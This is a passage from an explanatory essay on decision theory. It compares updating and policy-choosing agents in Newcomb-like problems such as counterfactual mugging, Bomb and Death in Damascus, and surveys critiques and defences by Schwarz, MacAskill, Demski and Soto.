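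Taylor's theorem shows that an updating causal agent never has reason to leave the best policy if it counts the predictor's simulation among the situations it may be in. The theorem does not cover a learner that records only the rewards from real rounds, because that learner leaves the simulation out.

There may also be several ratifiable policies. In one game, the agent faces an opponent that draws its action from the same policy. They get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, although it earns half as much as always choosing *a*. This is the same problem as in the coin game, except that the agent learns instead of reflecting.

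In Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will choose. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the best-looking action except when it occasionally explores can't do that, so it never settles on a policy. A learner that spreads its choices more smoothly, and becomes decisive only slowly, does better. In experiments on a version where the best policy is to go to one city two thirds of the time, this second learner reliably reached that policy if it became decisive slowly enough.

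Smooth choice does not solve the problem in general. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action equally often, but a learner near that policy moves away from it. They proved that the learner almost surely never settles. They suspected the same is true of a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In five runs, the learner kept swinging between the options, and each swing took longer than the last.

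In 2021, Bell and colleagues suggested two ways to address such failures. Researchers could extend the usual methods to detect and correct them, or a program could learn to predict the value of a whole policy directly. The second approach would avoid the problem in principle, but they thought it was not yet clear how practical it would be.

Aryal and colleagues took something like the second route in 2026 with the first working infra-Bayesian learner. Before each action, it compares the worst-case values of a list of candidate policies, some of which randomise. In a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and $10 in the closed one, it one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and two-boxed when it was below, the best policy in both cases. But the programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The result shows that a program can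 carry out the calculation, but not whether one could discover from experience that a predictor is there.

Another of their experiments did involve learning, and it shows the downside of worst-case planning. One of two options gives a reward more often, but in risky worlds it occasionally loses the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky and a Bayesian agent wrongly assumed that 1% were, its median regret was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, its median regret was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

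The program handles only problems without changing states, and Aryal and colleagues list decisions over several steps as future work. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has a single input, so the program searches only over the probability of one-boxing. With ten inputs and eleven candidate probabilities for each, the same search would compare 11¹⁰ policies, or about 26 billion.

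## Is it irrational to ignore inputs that were not received?

An updating agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. If the coin has landed tails, it ends up $100 better off than an agent that pays, although its policy's expected value under the prior was $4,950 lower. Both figures are correct, and the dispute is about which one a rational agent should go by once it has seen tails.

### Imitating an updating agent

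Soares and Fallenstein argue for choosing whole policies because an agent that does so can always imitate one that updates on its input. An updating agent can't always imitate a policy-choosing one, because after it sees the coin land tails, its calculation gives it no reason to pay.

The mathematics is simple. The best member of a set is at least as good as any other member:

max over *f* of EU(*f*) ≥ EU(the updating agent's policy)

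But both sides of this inequality use the agent's prior. Suppose the agent believes the coin is fair, but it lands heads only once in 1,000 tosses on average. The whole-policy agent pays, and loses an average of 0.999 × $100 − 0.001 × $10,000 = $89.90 per game. The updating agent refuses to pay and loses nothing. The whole-policy agent could also have refused, but its prior led it to expect a profit from paying. The prior has to be badly wrong to do harm in this game, since paying is profitable on average whenever the real chance of heads is above about 1%. An updating agent may start with the same mistaken belief, but that belief no longer affects its choice once it sees the result.

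Someone who has seen tails can accept that the prior was perfect and still ask why it should guide them now, since paying costs $100 and benefits nobody in the actual world.

### Asking the agent beforehand

Another argument for choosing whole policies relies on the updating agent's own standards. Before the toss, someone offers the agent a device that will force it to pay on tails. If the predictor has not yet examined the agent, accepting the device is worth $4,950, so the agent accepts. It would even pay for the device, to stop itself from later deciding as it normally does.

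The answer can change if the predictor copied the agent's program yesterday and will base its prediction on the copy. A causal agent treats the copy's behaviour as fixed. If the copy would pay with probability *r*, then:

EU(accept the device) = 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × *r* × $10,000

EU(decline it) = 0.5 × *r* × $10,000

The device now costs $50 on average, whatever *r* is, so the causal agent declines it. An evidential agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do still accepts, as long as it doesn't know how the coin landed.

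| When the offer comes | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor copies the agent | Accepts | Accepts |
| After the copying, before the agent learns the result | Declines | Accepts |
| After the agent sees tails | Declines | Declines |

Soares and Fallenstein find the same pattern in a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its copy. A causal agent will rewrite itself to cooperate if it can do so before the copying, but not if its only chance comes afterwards. It wants the same things at both times, but its view of what its choice can affect has changed. A causal agent free to rewrite itself would therefore do well whenever the predictor examines it after the rewriting, but it would still lose to anyone who already had its original code, as in the altered version of counterfactual blackmail. So the argument from self-modification takes a causal agent only part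 of the way to an updateless theory.

It is also unclear how much an agent's wish to be different proves. If someone offers a million dollars to anyone who takes a pill that makes them believe 7 is even, taking the pill may be rational, but 7 is still odd. The predictor in counterfactual mugging is less arbitrary, since it rewards the agent for what it would do, regardless of its beliefs. Even so, a reason to accept the device before the toss isn't automatically a reason to pay after the toss without it.

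Philosophers who study choices over time distinguish several ways of planning, a distinction that came up in the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). A naive agent makes the plan that looks best now and may abandon it later. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want at each later point and makes only plans it will carry out. A resolute agent, associated with Edward McClennen's 1990 work, carries out its plan even if by then it would otherwise prefer to do something else.

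A sophisticated agent refuses to pay the predictor, but it expected to refuse, so it hasn't broken any plan. One commenter pointed out that this makes it dynamically consistent in the usual philosophical sense. It would still accept the commitment device. Soto explained that by "stable" he meant a theory that doesn't need commitments, and the commenter replied that this seemed to beg the question. To show that a sophisticated agent is irrational, one would have to show that needing a commitment device is a fault in the agent, not just a misfortune.

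The argument has another gap. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Abram Demski says he knows of no theorem showing that an agent using UDT would not modify itself. He suspects that a UDT agent with a broad prior would rewrite itself out of ignorance.

### Paying a blackmailer one dollar

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a journal, which rejected it. He published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* and explained why he thought the theory was wrong. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a different presentation of the theory, appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

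Schwarz asks you to imagine that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in a situation like this again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing, because blackmailers rarely bother people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, and it is too late to choose not to be.

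As in counterfactual blackmail, this advice depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly targets someone who would refuse to pay. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and her error rate is above one in a million, FDT too recommends paying the $1.

Schwarz admitted that this wasn't much of an objection. He finds it obvious that you should pay, while Yudkowsky and Soares find it obvious that you shouldn't, and neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

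One reply from LessWrong, which a reader passed on to Schwarz, is that the story doesn't specify whether the blackmailer is facing the real you or only the version of you in her prediction, and that your decision settles which. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He understood the idea behind the reply but saw no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

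He also questioned whether FDT agents do better. Of two people already facing the blackmailer, the one who pays does better. Over their whole lives, the one who would refuse may do better, because blackmailers tend to leave her alone. An engineer designing an agent would care about the whole-life comparison, but its result depends on the agent's surroundings.

A commenter objected that if the predictors are infallible, the situations in which causal agents do better are impossible. Schwarz replied that his predictors could make mistakes, so these situations were only improbable. He preferred to test a theory on a wide range of problems without asking how an agent came to face them, though he couldn't prove this test was better. Those who defend evaluating whole policies disagree because an agent's policy helps determine which problems it faces.

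Schwarz's example *Procreation* challenges the defender's test. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. An agent in his position who follows causal decision theory stays childless and happy.

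The same commenter answered that FDT makes the man more likely to exist. Schwarz saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents did better. A family that follows FDT may last for many generations, all of them miserable, while one that follows causal decision theory ends with a happy, childless generation. FDT does better only if not existing counts as a loss for people who were never born.

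Schwarz thought that the apparent advantages of refusing blackmail and cooperating with a twin needed explaining, since similar situations must have been common in human evolution. He suggested that evolution could have changed what people want instead of how they decide. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay, even if she considers only the consequences of her act. Blackmailers will then learn to avoid her.

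His version of the Prisoner's Dilemma works similarly. Two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose one clone cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. If the other stays silent, they serve two years in total if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, they serve ten years in total whatever she does. Staying silent is never worse, so she doesn't need a new decision theory to cooperate.

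This explanation explains less when the agent would receive the payoff only in a world it has ruled out. To pay in counterfactual mugging for the same kind of reason, an agent would have to care about money it would have received if a coin had landed differently. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Schwarz thought this didn't matter much in practice because such situations almost never arise.

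### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) contains a case with much higher stakes. You have to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor predicted your choice by simulating you, and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict your behaviour again.

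FDT recommends taking Left. If dying is as bad as losing *D* dollars, the two policies for seeing the bomb cost:

Take Left: *D* × 10⁻²⁴

Take Right: about $100

Left is better under the prior unless *D* is above $10²⁶. But the person choosing can see the bomb and knows what will happen if they take either box.

MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring must take the act with the highest payoff. FDT violates it. MacAskill thinks a version of the principle for near-certainty would work just as well, which would answer the objection that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of such things.

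In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski accepted that FDT violates the principle once the agent has updated. He compared MacAskill's objection to a gambler's complaint after losing at odds of a trillion trillion to one. He argued that the strategy was right even though it sometimes loses, and that Bomb describes the one time it does. However, a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet, while the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live. The comparison works only if being the kind of agent that takes Left already counts as placing the bet.

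He also argued that a decision problem should clearly specify how agents end up in it. In Bomb, the predictor determines this, and about one in a trillion trillion agents who would take Left sees a bomb. If we remove the predictor and leave only the bomb and the $100 exit, FDT also recommends Right. An updating agent treats the two versions as the same problem because the boxes in front of it and their effects are the same, but an FDT agent treats them as different because it also considers how the bomb got there.

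The original story doesn't say what the simulated person saw. One commenter on MacAskill's critique considered both possibilities. If the simulated person saw an empty Left box, they would have taken it, so a real person who sees a bomb knows the predictor made a mistake. UDT then recommends Right, and there is no dispute. If the simulated person saw a bomb, a real person can't tell whether they are the simulation. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

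Even so, the commenter thought a selfish person could reasonably take Right. If they are simulated, the simulation will end as soon as they choose, so their choice won't affect them. If they are real, taking Left will kill them. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks histories of the world and has no way to mark one person in a history as "me". Another commenter replied that, before opening their eyes, the same selfish person would want to bind themselves to take Left. The first agreed, but added that the person hadn't done so and now had the bomb in front of them. Both ended up thinking Right would be rational for such a person.

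*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by starting from the link between agent and predictor. Someone who correctly predicts a calculator's answer to 34 + 42 has computed the same function as the calculator. Likewise, the predictor has computed the agent's decision procedure, so changing what that procedure returns would also change the prediction.

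MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign means the opposite abroad, but different functions if it means the same. He also points out that a predictor might rely on much cruder evidence than a simulation, such as whether you are Scottish or English. FDT would then probably recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even though the case for taking only one doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

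Demski agreed that nobody had a satisfactory account of this link. He thought he would need one anyway to decide which physical processes are conscious. But the difficulty doesn't affect every whole-policy rule. If a problem specifies the outcome of every policy, as Alice's card game does, an agent can pick the best policy without deciding which objects are running its program.

### The best disposition and the best act

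MacAskill proposes evaluating dispositions and acts separately. We can ask which disposition has the best effects and which act does, and there is no reason to expect the answers to match. He thinks defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even if it is better to be someone who cooperates, because other people may notice what sort of person you are. In counterfactual mugging, this would mean that the agent should want to be the sort that pays, but that it acts irrationally when it pays.

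The philosopher David Gauthier argued instead for choosing among whole policies. Schwarz thought Yudkowsky and Soares should have discussed Gauthier's theory in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, because he found both so similar to FDT.

An agent can suffer from being unable to bind itself even when nobody is predicting it. In 2004, the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. He offers them to Eve one at a time. She enjoys every piece, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worse than going without the apple. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she is better off taking each piece, whatever she does with the others. So Eve takes them all and is expelled. If she could bind herself, she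 could take the first thousand and stop.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne didn't think this counted against Eve's way of deciding. In their view, if a rule leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, the problem is that inability, not the rule. The updating agent in counterfactual mugging can use the same defence, since it would have accepted the device if someone had offered it in time. Christopher Meacham rejected the defence in 2010 and suggested a decision procedure that Soares and Fallenstein consider similar to Dai's.

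Demski also resisted separating dispositions from acts. He thinks the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should consist of the best acts. He favoured FDT partly because causal and evidential agents would often choose it over their own theories, while FDT agents would choose to keep theirs. MacAskill's method can also be used to evaluate what an algorithm should return on a given input, and Demski thinks the best answer in Bomb is then Left. Evaluating everything separately therefore gives two verdicts about the same choice, and the person in front of the boxes can act on only one. MacAskill would act on the verdict about the act, because he thinks a good disposition doesn't make the acts it leads to rational.

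MacAskill also noted that the best disposition depends on the world one lives in. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to follow some other theory. Choosing a disposition therefore requires probabilities for different worlds, and it isn't obvious whose probabilities to use or from what time.

### Which prior should the agent use?

Demski's standard is expected utility under the prior for the decision problem. MacAskill replied with an example in which your prior was that you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argued that, by Demski's standard, you should still choose avocado. Demski answered that a policy can include "if I turn out to like hummus, choose hummus", and that this does better under the prior than always choosing avocado. Demski was right about that example.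 Nobody rewards you for what you would have eaten if your tastes had been different, so you choose hummus whether you follow the best policy or update.

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski raised a harder problem for the view he defends. The predictor comes back every week and asks for another $100 on the basis of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid $10,000 each week that the agent would have paid on tails. Each week's offer is as good under the prior as the first, so a UDT agent that can afford it keeps paying. After 100 weeks, it has paid $10,000 because of a coin that landed tails nearly two years earlier. Demski expects that many people who would pay the first time will feel foolish long before then.

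His explanation is that whoever sets a puzzle like counterfactual mugging implicitly gives the agent a suitable prior, so that it knows the coin is fair and has no competing reasons to refuse. A real agent would have to learn what situation it was in, and for that it needs a broad prior, which will include some very strange worlds. Suppose it initially assigned probability one half to a world of lizards who reward agents for having a policy of updating. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent refuses to pay the predictor on Earth. It keeps refusing no matter how much evidence it gets that it lives on Earth, because it never removes the lizard world from its calculation.

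An updating agent with the same prior would soon have stopped worrying about lizards. Both kinds of agent need a prior, but evidence can correct an updating agent's mistakes in a way it can't correct a whole-policy agent's. Choosing policies therefore shifts much of the difficulty to choosing the prior.

Demski imagines an opponent replying that the agent has no choice but to trust its prior, since this is the best description of the world it can give. He answers that having a reason in one's prior isn't the same as having a good reason. Suppose programmers want to give an AI the human prior but can't decide between two candidates, one of which would lead to a catastrophe by the standards of the other. They would want the AI to find out which candidate was right and use it, instead of hedging between the two forever. Demski thinks people are in much the same position about their own priors,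 and should update as they learn which prior they endorse.

One way to do this is to update the prior after a delay. Under a condition he calls Eventual Learning, the agent chooses policies using the beliefs it had at some earlier time, and that time keeps moving forward. Suppose it always uses its beliefs from ten weeks ago. If it first hears about the coin in week 1, it pays for ten weeks, losing $1,000. In week 11 it uses its beliefs from week 1, which include the tails result, so it stops. If the predictor tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because its beliefs from ten weeks ago never include the latest result.

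This agent would eventually forget about the lizards too, but it isn't stable. Under its original prior, every further payment on the first coin was worth $4,950, so at the start it would have wanted to commit itself to keep paying. Demski used Eventual Learning to show how much the usual defence of UDT assumes about learning, and did not claim that rationality requires it.

Demski also suggested treating the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain, so that one that requires endless sacrifices gets less weight. In counterfactual mugging, however, the heads branch has nothing to offer the tails branch in return for the $100. He had not worked out a version that solved this problem.

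*Open-minded updatelessness* takes another approach, for agents that have failed to think of some possibilities. When such an agent thinks of a new one, it revises its prior to include it and judges its earlier commitments again by the revised prior. Seeing the coin land tails doesn't trigger a revision, because the agent had already thought of that. This helps an agent that had never imagined lizards, but not one that gave them too much weight from the start.

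A commenter on Soto's post proposed that agents should update on the results of their calculations but not on what they observe. Such an agent could think as much as it liked and would still pay when the predictor tossed a coin. It would refuse when the predictor used a digit of pi that the agent had already calculated, and the commenter was willing to accept that loss. Soto doubted there was a sharp line between calculations and observations. He also thought agents might be tempted to ignore certain calculations if this gave them an advantage over others.

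Replying to Soto's post, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said he was concerned with a different problem, which is that the earlier self still has to use its prior to decide which actions should depend on which information.

For example, suppose two agents must each insist or give way. If both insist, each loses 10. If only one insists, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 2. Insisting is better for an agent that thinks the other is more than 10/11 (about 91%) likely to give way. If each starts out 95% sure that the other will give way, and commits before learning anything about the other, both insist and both lose 10. An agent that waited to see what the other did could avoid the clash by giving way, but an opponent who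 knew it would do this would always insist. Soto concluded that updateless agents with different priors may fail to coordinate.
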